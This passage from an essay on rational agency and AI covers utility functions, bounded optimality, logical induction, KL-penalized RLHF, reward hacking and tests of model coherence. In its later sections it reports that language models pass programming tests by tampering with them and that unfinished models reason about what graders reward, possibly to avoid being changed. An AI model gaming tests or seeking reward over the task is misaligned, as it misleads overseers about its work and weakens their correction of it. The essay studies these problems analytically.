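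A defender of expected utility theory can say that all these examples use the wrong utility function. If the owner cares about the floor, the robot's effort and her ability to stop it, the function should include them. A suitable function over whole histories would assign high utility to evenings when the robot fills the tub, turns off the tap, leaves everything else alone and obeys her. A robot that maximized this function would make no pointless checks, because they would lower its score.

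As an earlier section showed, for any policy there is a utility function that fits it, so one exists for filling a tub and stopping. But the proof starts from the policy the designer is trying to get, so it doesn't give her a way to find the function. If she writes the function by hand and leaves something out, a maximizer may choose the plan in which the omission matters most.

She could let the robot learn the function instead. Soares notes that nobody could write down what a cat looks like, but it isn't too hard to specify a program that learns to recognize cats. He thinks the same may be true of human values. Thorstad argues that trained systems already apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. Thornley gives four reasons why learning could still fail: developers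 may reward the wrong things, a system may learn the wrong thing from the right rewards, nobody can yet check what it learned, and it might begin to work against its developers during training.

Shutdown is the hardest item to leave to the utility function. An owner who was sure the function was right would rarely need a shutdown button, since the robot would stop whenever stopping was best. She wants one in case the function is wrong, and the error could be in the part that makes the robot obey the button.

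## Theories of agents with limited computation

A robot with the right utility function still has to work out which actions maximize it, and expected utility theory assumes that this takes no time or computing power. Herbert Simon, who proposed satisficing, objected to that assumption in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power available to real organisms. He called this bounded rationality.

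In chess, for example, the ideal theory gives almost no guidance to a programmer who needs a good move within three minutes. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore end the game before the first move, either by one resigning or by both agreeing to a draw.

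### How hard it is to plan and to update beliefs

Schwarz imagines a robot with beliefs and desires about only 50 propositions, such as whether it is warm outside. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, and the robot needs a probability and a utility for each, or about 2.25 quadrillion numbers. A designer can reduce this number by assuming that some propositions are unrelated. Suppose warm weather makes both an open window and people on the street more likely, but once we know whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change the probability that people are on the street. We then need five numbers instead of seven for the probabilities of all eight combinations, and the reduction is much larger with more propositions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such relations.

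Planning ahead adds another difficulty, because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. If steam fogs its camera, the robot faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but doesn't see the state itself. Suppose the robot can run the tap, close the tap or wipe the camera, and after each action the tub either looks full or doesn't. A plan must specify one action for the first step, one for each of the two possible observations at the second step, one for each of the four possible observation sequences at the third, and so on. For T steps that makes 2ᵀ − 1 choices with three options each, so there are 3^(2ᵀ − 1) plans.

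| Steps | Choices in a plan | Number of plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ |

The robot doesn't have to check these plans one by one, but probably no fast method works in every case. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for instance with its square or cube. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that an agent that sees the state can find an optimal policy this quickly. For an agent with partial observations, they proved that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast algorithm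 for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Omid Madani and colleagues later proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan has an expected return above a given number.

Updating beliefs is also hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly, such as sudoku, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as anything in that class. To see why inference is NP-hard, suppose a network represents a logic puzzle. A coin flip sets each of the puzzle's switches, and a lamp lights up only if the switches satisfy all the rules. The probability that the lamp lights up is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could always quickly calculate this probability, or even estimate it to within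 a factor of two, could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

These results are about the hardest cases, and an ordinary bathroom may be much easier. The conclusion that a problem is slow to solve also depends on P, the class of problems with fast algorithms, being smaller than NP or PSPACE, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Schwarz explains that in practice, designers let a system look only a few steps ahead, approximate the probabilities, and spend more effort when more is at stake. But expected utility theory doesn't specify which approximations to use.

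### From perfect rationality to the best program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare four properties that a designer could aim for. The most demanding is perfect rationality, which requires the best of all possible policies:

f_opt = argmax[f] V(f, E)

Here E is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V(f, E) is the expected utility of policy f across them. The formula allows any policy f, including ones that no program on a real computer can carry out. In tournament chess, for example, the best policy plays a perfect move in every position before time runs out.

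Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. It has the same goal as perfect rationality but ignores the time spent thinking. A chess program can meet this standard by searching every line of play to the end, though it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In an example from an essay published by Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of a car's path isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

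An agent with metalevel rationality also chooses what to think about. For each decision, it picks the sequence of computations c that maximizes

utility of the action that c leads to − cost of carrying out c

The statistician I. J. Good proposed this idea using chess as an example. However, finding the best computations itself takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem. The ideal search would examine only the few lines of play that reveal the best move, but a program would need to know a lot about the answer to pick them out.

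Bounded optimality avoids this by optimizing the program instead of any single decision:

l_opt = argmax[l ∈ L_M] V(l, M, E)

M is a particular machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility that program l achieves on that machine, including any loss from acting late. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must do best. The standard is therefore always achievable, but finding the best program is difficult. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2^67,108,864 possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

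Since V includes everything that happens as a result of running the program, a bounded-optimal agent produces the best achievable behaviour by its designer's standard. But that standard is a utility function over histories of the world, and the designer can get it wrong. A utility function that rewards only a full tub may seem adequate on hardware that can only open and close a valve, because the best program may just refill the tub when the level drops, as a toilet cistern does. The mistake may become apparent with a capable robot, for which the best program may guard the tub all night.

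### A crude program with a short deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with a machine that sorts letters. It has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it can run three reading procedures:

- a quick one that takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time;
- a medium one that takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time;
- a careful one that takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time.

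A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter is worth 0. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed. The table gives the expected value of four programs.

| Program | 4-second deadline | 8-second deadline | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
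| Careful | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a 4-second deadline, the quick procedure is bounded optimal because neither of the others finishes, even though it is wrong four times out of five. With an 8-second deadline, the careful procedure is best. If the deadline is uncertain, the careful procedure does worse than the medium one because the careful procedure finishes in time for only 30% of letters.

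Russell and Subramanian also simulated a sorter that could use 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, an optimized sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also did better than any single network when arrival times varied more, because it nearly always had an answer ready.

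Finding the best programs was possible because the problem was simple. Each letter was a separate problem, the machine could only run ready-made procedures in a fixed order, and the designer knew how long each one took and how good it was. Some of this knowledge can be learned. If the learned procedures are within 0.05 of the best possible and the estimates of their quality are off by at most 0.02, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most 0.05 + 2·0.02 = 0.09. But nobody has a comparable method for finding the best program for a household robot.

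### Ignoring small differences in speed

A minor hardware upgrade can also change which program is best. On a machine 25% faster, the medium procedure finishes in exactly 4 seconds and replaces the quick one as the best choice for that deadline. Russell and Subramanian introduced asymptotic bounded optimality because the strict standard may be too fragile to support general results. Researchers in the theory of algorithms similarly focus on how running time grows with the size of a problem and ignore whether one program is always twice as fast as another.

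A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ for which

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster. Once environments are complex enough, the program running on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any other program running on the original machine. The definition sets no limit on k, so a program could meet it and still need a machine a billion times faster. Russell and Subramanian would be satisfied with a program that meets the definition only if k were not enormous.

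Under the looser standard, we can write one program for many deadlines. We take the best programs for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and run them one after another. For the letters, this means doing nothing, then running the quick procedure twice, then the careful one. On a machine four times faster, this sequence never does worse than the best program for any particular deadline on the original machine. This is because, for any deadline of T seconds, the sequence includes a program designed for a deadline between T and 2T seconds. That program and everything before it take less than 4T seconds in total on the original machine, and so less than T on the faster one.

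### Deciding how long to think

If thinking takes time and effort, an agent should consider how much thinking to do, but this also takes time and effort. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first her options are amounts of money. If we account for the effort of thinking, they also include ways of choosing an amount, then ways of choosing between those ways, and so on without end. It is then unclear which of these problems she should solve, or whether the whole series has a solution.

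An agent can maximize expected utility without calculating it, and Schwarz points out that stopping to calculate can be a mistake. Suppose a walker can turn left, turn right, or stop to calculate which is better and then go that way. If calculating takes time, turning left or turning right generally has a higher expected utility than stopping. Habits and plans can therefore be good ways to maximize expected utility. But a walker who doesn't know which way is better still needs a rule for when to stop and think.

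One proposed solution adds levels of deliberation until more make no difference, then takes the best option in the resulting problem. Another relies on a proof that, above some level, all further deliberation leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that real people face so many levels of problems, since each level takes much more effort to solve than the one below it and the benefits soon shrink.

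Thorstad also objects that these solutions count an action as rational whenever rational deliberation produced it. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Relying on quick reasoning may be a sensible policy, because checking every answer takes effort, but the belief still seems irrational. Thorstad therefore argues for assessing the belief, the reasoning and the choice of how to reason separately. Other philosophers instead weaken the standard for actions, so that a shopper isn't irrational for picking a decent bottle of vinegar rather than finding the best one.

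Bounded optimality stops the agent's regress by putting the rule for when to stop thinking into the program, so the agent follows the rule without having to justify it each time. A comment on *Embedded self-justification, or something like that* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its programmers fixed how it updates its network from training data, and AlphaGo cannot evaluate that method.

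Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as a goal for agent design, raises two problems with it. The standard depends on which problems we expect the agent to face, and it isn't obvious how to choose these. Even when we know them, designing the best agent is usually intractable. A designer still has to decide how long to spend looking for a better program. Bounded optimality gives her a way to compare two programs, but little help in finding a good one.

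### Beliefs about unfinished calculations

Limited computation also affects what an agent should believe. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the person already accepts. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should therefore be certain of it, even though she hasn't had time to work it out.

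Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Levine describes it as a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price on a given day is the agent's current probability for it. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The only requirement is that the prices never let a trader make unlimited profits if it runs in polynomial time and can lose only a limited amount.

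Suppose each day the market has to price the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, long before anyone can calculate that digit. If 10% of these claims are true and no fast method can predict which, the price should settle at about 10 cents. If it stayed at 30 cents, a trader who sold one share a day would pay out $1 on a tenth of her shares and make an average profit of 20 cents a share. Her profits would grow without limit, which the condition rules out.

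The guarantee covers the long run, not the quality of the prices on any particular day. The known algorithm is also extremely slow. It finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and to keep traders from overspending, it has to consider every combination of true and false statements that the proofs so far allow. With 50 open statements, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations. Unlike AIXI, the algorithm can be run exactly on a computer, but it takes far more computation than the traders it protects against. It shows that reasonable beliefs about unfinished calculations are possible, but it isn't a practical way for a household robot to form them.

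### Human shortcuts as good use of limited resources

In cognitive science, a similar approach serves to explain behaviour rather than to design agents. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented systematic errors in human judgment. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, recounts how this led people to doubt that humans are rational animals. Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that many apparent errors may come from using limited mental resources well. In simplified form, they look for the mental strategy that maximizes

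expected utility of the result − cost of the time and effort used

Suppose a driver estimates the length of a trip by starting from a similar trip that takes 30 minutes and adjusting. The correct answer is 46 minutes, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. She loses 1 point for each minute of error and 3 points for the effort of each adjustment. The first adjustment brings her estimate to 38 and reduces the error by 8 minutes, and the second brings it to 42 and reduces the error by 4. A third would save only 2 points and lose 3, so she does better to stop at 42, even though her estimate is still too close to the number she started from, an error that psychologists call anchoring.

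This kind of explanation can be too easy to give. A researcher who may freely choose the available strategies and the penalties for computation and error can make almost any mistake look like a good use of resources, just as every policy fits some utility function. The explanation is more convincing if the researcher measures the penalties separately, for example by checking whether people adjust further when the penalty for error rises.

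### Whether to expect an elegant theory

Some AI safety researchers hope for a general theory of agents with limited computation that is as clean as expected utility theory. Researchers in this tradition often use the slogan "we are confused about agency" to argue for delaying advanced AI. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on AIXI with Hutter, gives about 65% odds that the slogan is simply wrong. Decision theory, economics, learning theory and other fields already explain a lot about agency, and he compares the subject to biology, where general principles such as evolution apply to organisms that work in very different ways.

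The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who say we are confused accept that we have a theory. They mean that the existing paradigm, expected utility maximization, has anomalies and limitations which suggest that a much better one remains to be found. Physicists before Einstein could also have pointed to many successful equations involving space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that their basic concepts needed no revision.

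Wyeth answered that expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents and that he doesn't expect a very clean theory for bounded ones. He sees no reason in advance to expect a single elegant theory, as one might in physics, and thinks different theories may suit different aspects of agency. Ngo acknowledged that his argument relied on a clean new paradigm for bounded agents, and that he hadn't recognized this as their central disagreement. Another commenter argued that a theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded agents as the bound disappears. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but pointed out that the requirement doesn't show such a theory exists.

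Wyeth later told another commenter that we already have reasonably good concepts for discussing self-improving agents, including logical induction. But he added that theoretically justified self-improving systems tend to be impractical compared with "hackier" machine-learning methods, which he finds neither surprising nor confusing. He also doubts that more practical versions would be enough for safety, because an agent whose design we understand can still become opaque as it learns. He would rather study narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

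The complexity results give Wyeth some support, since they suggest that no single method will plan well and quickly in every environment. But they don't rule out an elegant theory of these limits, and bounded optimality can already be defined in one line. The definition doesn't explain how to construct the programs that meet it, and Russell and Subramanian themselves expected the details of those programs to be "rather arcane" and largely the product of learning. Ngo could be right that better concepts would explain bounded agents more deeply, even if building a good one still required trial and error.

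## How working systems are optimized and how coherent they are

To train a language model, developers take a large neural network, choose a number that they can calculate from its output, and use gradient descent to improve that number. Nobody writes a utility function for the model and then looks for the program that maximizes it. Developers also change which number they improve as training goes on.

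### From predicting text to earning reward

In the first stage, text prediction, the model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If it gave probability p to the one that actually came next, its loss is −log p. Training reduces the average loss.

Suppose that in the training texts, "the tub is" continues with "full" 70% of the time and with "empty" 30% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a more confident model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has one of 0.76. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data, and its loss doesn't depend on whether any real tub is full.

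A good predictor also reproduces people's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. We want a model to know about the misconception but not to repeat it in half of its answers. The paper describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps.

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. The result is the starting model.
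2. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of the starting model's answers. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers assume that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). For rewards of 1 and 0, this is 73%.
3. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the starting model.

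Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. The third step aims to maximize

average of r(y) − β · average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both averages are over the trained model's answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The best policy is

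π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) includes a proof that no other policy does as well for any β above zero. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered this solution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

### Why the best policy is random

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the worse answer, whose reward is 0, with probability 0.9, and the better answer, whose reward is 1, with probability 0.1. The worse answer keeps its weight of 0.9 because exp(0) is 1, and the better answer's weight becomes 0.1·exp(1/β).

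| β | Weight of the worse answer | Weight of the better answer | Best probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 5.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2,203 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.25, the best policy still gives the worse answer 14% of the time, so a perfectly trained model would too. Always giving the better answer earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.25·log(10) = 0.58, for a total of 0.42. The best policy earns a reward of only 0.86, but its penalty is 0.40, for a total of 0.46.

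An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers to randomize like this, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts and so can't exceed the best of them. The penalized objective can favor randomizing because it depends on the model's own probabilities as well as its answers.

The penalty also gives some of the protection that a quantilizer offers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.25, the best policy gives any answer at most exp(4), or about 55, times as often as the starting model does. An answer that the starting model gives one time in a billion therefore stays very rare, even if it exploits a flaw in the reward. But a learned reward model's scores may span a wider range, and a flaw that produces a very high score can overcome the penalty.

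Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety this way in translation, summarization and dialogue. Korbak and colleagues stress that a perfect reward would not prevent this. Even if one story were the best, we wouldn't want a model that could tell only that story.

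Korbak and colleagues prefer to think of the penalized objective as updating beliefs. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and combining them gives the best policy. This view separates two mistakes a developer can make, choosing a bad target and failing to train a model that matches a good one. They conclude that reward maximization may be the wrong framework for language models altogether, though they admit that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training.

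Developers can't calculate the best policy by listing every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they instead sample answers, score them and adjust the model a little each time, so a real model only approximates the formula. Many developers also no longer use the penalty everywhere. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025) leaves the penalty out, calls this common practice, and reports that training remained stable.

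The difference probably comes from the source of the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that such a reward model learns from answers written by the starting model, so its scores become less reliable for unfamiliar answers. A program that checks whether a sum is right doesn't have this weakness.

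It is also unclear how much the penalty helped. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at a given distance from the starting model, an explicit penalty increased the measured reward but not the true reward. Stopping training early did about as well.

### An axiomatic case for random choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asks whether an agent could have a principled reason to randomize. His answer, published in July 2026, separates chance from choice. Whether a plug leaks is a matter of chance, and whether the robot replaces it is a matter of choice. Pitis keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for chance but not for choice. For choices he requires the following:

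- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action.
- Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never makes the agent's situation worse.

If there are at least three actions, an agent that meets these conditions must choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/T), for some positive number T. The exponential form comes mostly from the first condition. Suppose A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and a one-point advantage makes an action three times as probable. Then A, which is two points better than C, must be nine times as probable. Only an exponential function turns added points into multiplied probabilities in this way.

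The second condition determines what it is worth to have a choice:

value of the choice = T·log(sum of exp(value/T) over the actions)

For example, if the robot has two ways to fill the tub, each worth 5, and T is 1, having the choice is worth 5 + log(2) = 5.69. If someone else chooses for it by flipping a coin, the result is worth only 5. The extra 0.69 is the value the robot places on being the one who chooses.

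Pitis acknowledges that his axioms assume this value instead of explaining it. He says that whether an agent should value its own ability to choose is a design decision, and that the second condition is a strong assumption. His axioms don't determine T either. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving T, so the right amount of randomness can only be defined relative to the scale of the rewards.

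The first condition can also give bad results. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule gives each answer the same probability, so the model outputs one of the ten paraphrases 91% of the time, although there are only two distinct answers.

His theorem covers agents that get a bonus for randomness, but not agents that are penalized for moving away from a starting model. For those agents, he only sketches the axiom needed, in which the ratio between two probabilities also depends on their ratio in the starting model. The work is therefore a partial step towards a theory of rational agency that fits how developers train language models, but someone who accepts independence for choices as well as chance has no reason to adopt it.

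### Reward as a training signal and as a goal

Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training that maximizes reward need not produce a system whose goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Given the choice, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza.

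His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for language models. In simplified form, each update is

change in the model = step size · (reward − average reward) · direction that makes the sampled answer more probable

If an answer gets a higher reward than average, the update strengthens whatever in the network produced it. The reward only determines the sign and size of the change. The model needn't receive it as an input or have any concept of it. Turner therefore thinks of reward as something that shapes a mind, unlike a utility function, which measures how good outcomes are.

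Training can also reward several goals equally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Because the coin never moved, running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

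Another reason to keep the two apart comes from the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose. They solve the formula for the best policy for r, which gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

and put this into the formula for people's comparisons. The constant cancels, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as the three-step method. The objective is the same in theory, yet nothing gives the model a reward during training. If a model trained in the usual way necessarily wanted reward, it would be hard to say what a model trained in this way wants.

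Turner's critics doubt that the argument applies very widely. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues reward, at least as its planner represents it. Turner accepts that AIXI, which plans in this way, maximizes reward in theory. Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish what the training algorithm optimizes, which is reward, from what the trained policy pursues, which depends on what it learned.

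The dispute returned when language models began to pass programming tests by tampering with them. Turner replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that his claim had never been about gaming a specification. A model that edits a test satisfies the specification in an unintended way, but it may not be pursuing the reward itself. One response to the same essay partly agrees. It doubts that OpenAI's o3 would tamper with its own reward signal if it could, and suggests that o3 aims to "solve the task", at least when coding. But what counts as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant, so training could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if the model were pursuing reward.

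Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives other than a desire for reward would produce similar behaviour in training, and that some are at least as plausible. It also reports early signs of such motives. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Unfinished versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly, without prompting, about what a grader would reward. Such reasoning doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

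MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest that we might find out what a system's goal is by changing one thing about its situation at a time and seeing which changes it adapts to. For example, a man who turns on his sprinkler to make the grass greener would use it less if his grass needed less water, which shows that he cares about the grass. Likewise, a model that changes its political opinions to match each user's may have the goal of pleasing users. Højmark and colleagues similarly give a model contrasting beliefs to measure whether it seeks reward.

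### When a proxy can be hacked

The reward used to train a model is only a proxy for what people want, whatever the model learns to pursue. Korbak and colleagues note that in two well-known projects, the people who compared answers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if an agent could switch to a policy that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. They prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where either the proxy or the true reward treats all policies as equally good.

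A proxy can be hackable even if it puts every single answer in the right order. Suppose three answers have these rewards:

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 |

A model that gives the excellent answer 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time scores 0.6 on both the proxy reward and the true reward. If it switches to the mediocre answer every time, its proxy reward rises to 0.9 and its true reward falls to 0.5. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, so for any two rewards with really different weights, some change like this one will raise one and lower the other.

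The definition is strict, and a proxy that fails it won't necessarily make training go wrong. In the example, a model that maximized the proxy perfectly would always give the excellent answer. Training may also never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. And an imperfect proxy can be safe if we consider only a few policies, such as the three that always give the same answer. The theorem shows that a designer can't rule out hacking in advance just by making the proxy nearly right, and that she also has to know which policies training will reach.

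### Do models choose consistently?

We can also test models' consistency without knowing their goals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews such tests and explains the theorems behind them.

One test of coherence uses shopping choices. On Monday, tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and a customer buys 2 packets of tea and 5 of coffee for £12. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 packets of tea and 2 of coffee, again for £12. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £9. She chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, so no utility function that values more of both goods fits her choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that such a function exists exactly when the choices contain no contradiction of this kind, including in longer chains of choices.

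Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the contradictions are. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what the customer spent, and lower that fraction until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction at which this happens, which is 9/12, or 0.75, for this customer and 1 for a perfectly consistent one.

Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, delayed payments, sharing with others, and food. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so GPT-3.5 had few chances to be inconsistent. A program that always spent half its money on each good would score a perfect 1 without valuing either. Other researchers found that assigning a model a role, such as an economist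 or a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

Models do worse on harder tests of coherence. Andrews reports that in 2026 Tak and colleagues tested models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned at greater length did much better. In 2025, Chadwick and colleagues built working money pumps and Dutch books against language models. A Dutch book is possible if, for example, a model gives a 60% chance both to rain tomorrow and to no rain. It should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and pay £1 whether or not it rains.

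Models that violate the rules of probability more also seem to make less accurate forecasts. Paleka and colleagues asked models to forecast logically related events and found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reasoned at length. The more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

The best-known evidence for preference coherence in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which fitted utility functions to models' choices between pairs of described outcomes. According to Andrews's summary, larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms, though they sometimes had unappealing goals.

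This seems to conflict with the violations that Tak and colleagues found, but the two projects covered different questions, and a model can be consistent about one kind of choice and not about another. A forced choice between two outcomes also hides any gaps in the model's preferences, as do the comparisons that train a reward model. And the choices are only statements about imagined outcomes, so the model may not act on them when it has tools and a job to do.

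The same network can also answer as a cautious pensioner or a reckless gambler. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each set of questions, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. A good score then applies only to the model in that role, and a utility function that fits it there may not fit it in other roles.

Andrews would like to use such tests in training, by penalizing a model in proportion to its inconsistency. This needs no human judgments, because a program can generate the questions and check the answers. He acknowledges that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

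### Consistent errors and scattered ones

*The Hot Mess of AI*, published in 2026, takes a different approach and looks at how models fail. It borrows a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an owner asks for 40 litres of water in the tub. One robot always runs 50 litres. Its bias is 10 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 100. Another runs 30 litres half the time and 50 the other half. Its average is right, but its variance is 100, so it has the same error. The first robot behaves as if pursuing a slightly different goal, while the second doesn't seem to be pursuing any particular wrong amount.

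The paper runs models on the same tasks many times and measures what share of the error comes from variance. It calls this share incoherence, which here describes a model's results rather than its preference rankings. On all the tasks and leading models it examined, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This suggests that the failures of capable systems on hard problems may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

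But because the measure is a share, it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 90 to 9 and variance from 10 to 6, the total error drops from 100 to 15, but the share due to variance rises from 10% to 40%. Low bias is also little reassurance if a rare error would be catastrophic. And a model with a stable objective can still show variance, because the best policy under the penalized objective is random.

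Business simulations test whether a model can stay on course for longer. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each step is easy, but there are a great many of them. In the first published results, the best model finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, well ahead of the one person who tried the task, but it lost money in its worst run. Every model had runs that went off course because it misread a delivery date, forgot an order, or became absorbed in something irrelevant. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that agents fail to behave consistently over long periods.

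Those models are now well out of date, so we can learn little from their scores about how often current models fail in this way. But the scores do show why an average over five runs can mislead, since a shop owner who hires such an agent gets only one run.

### Long tasks and exceeded limits

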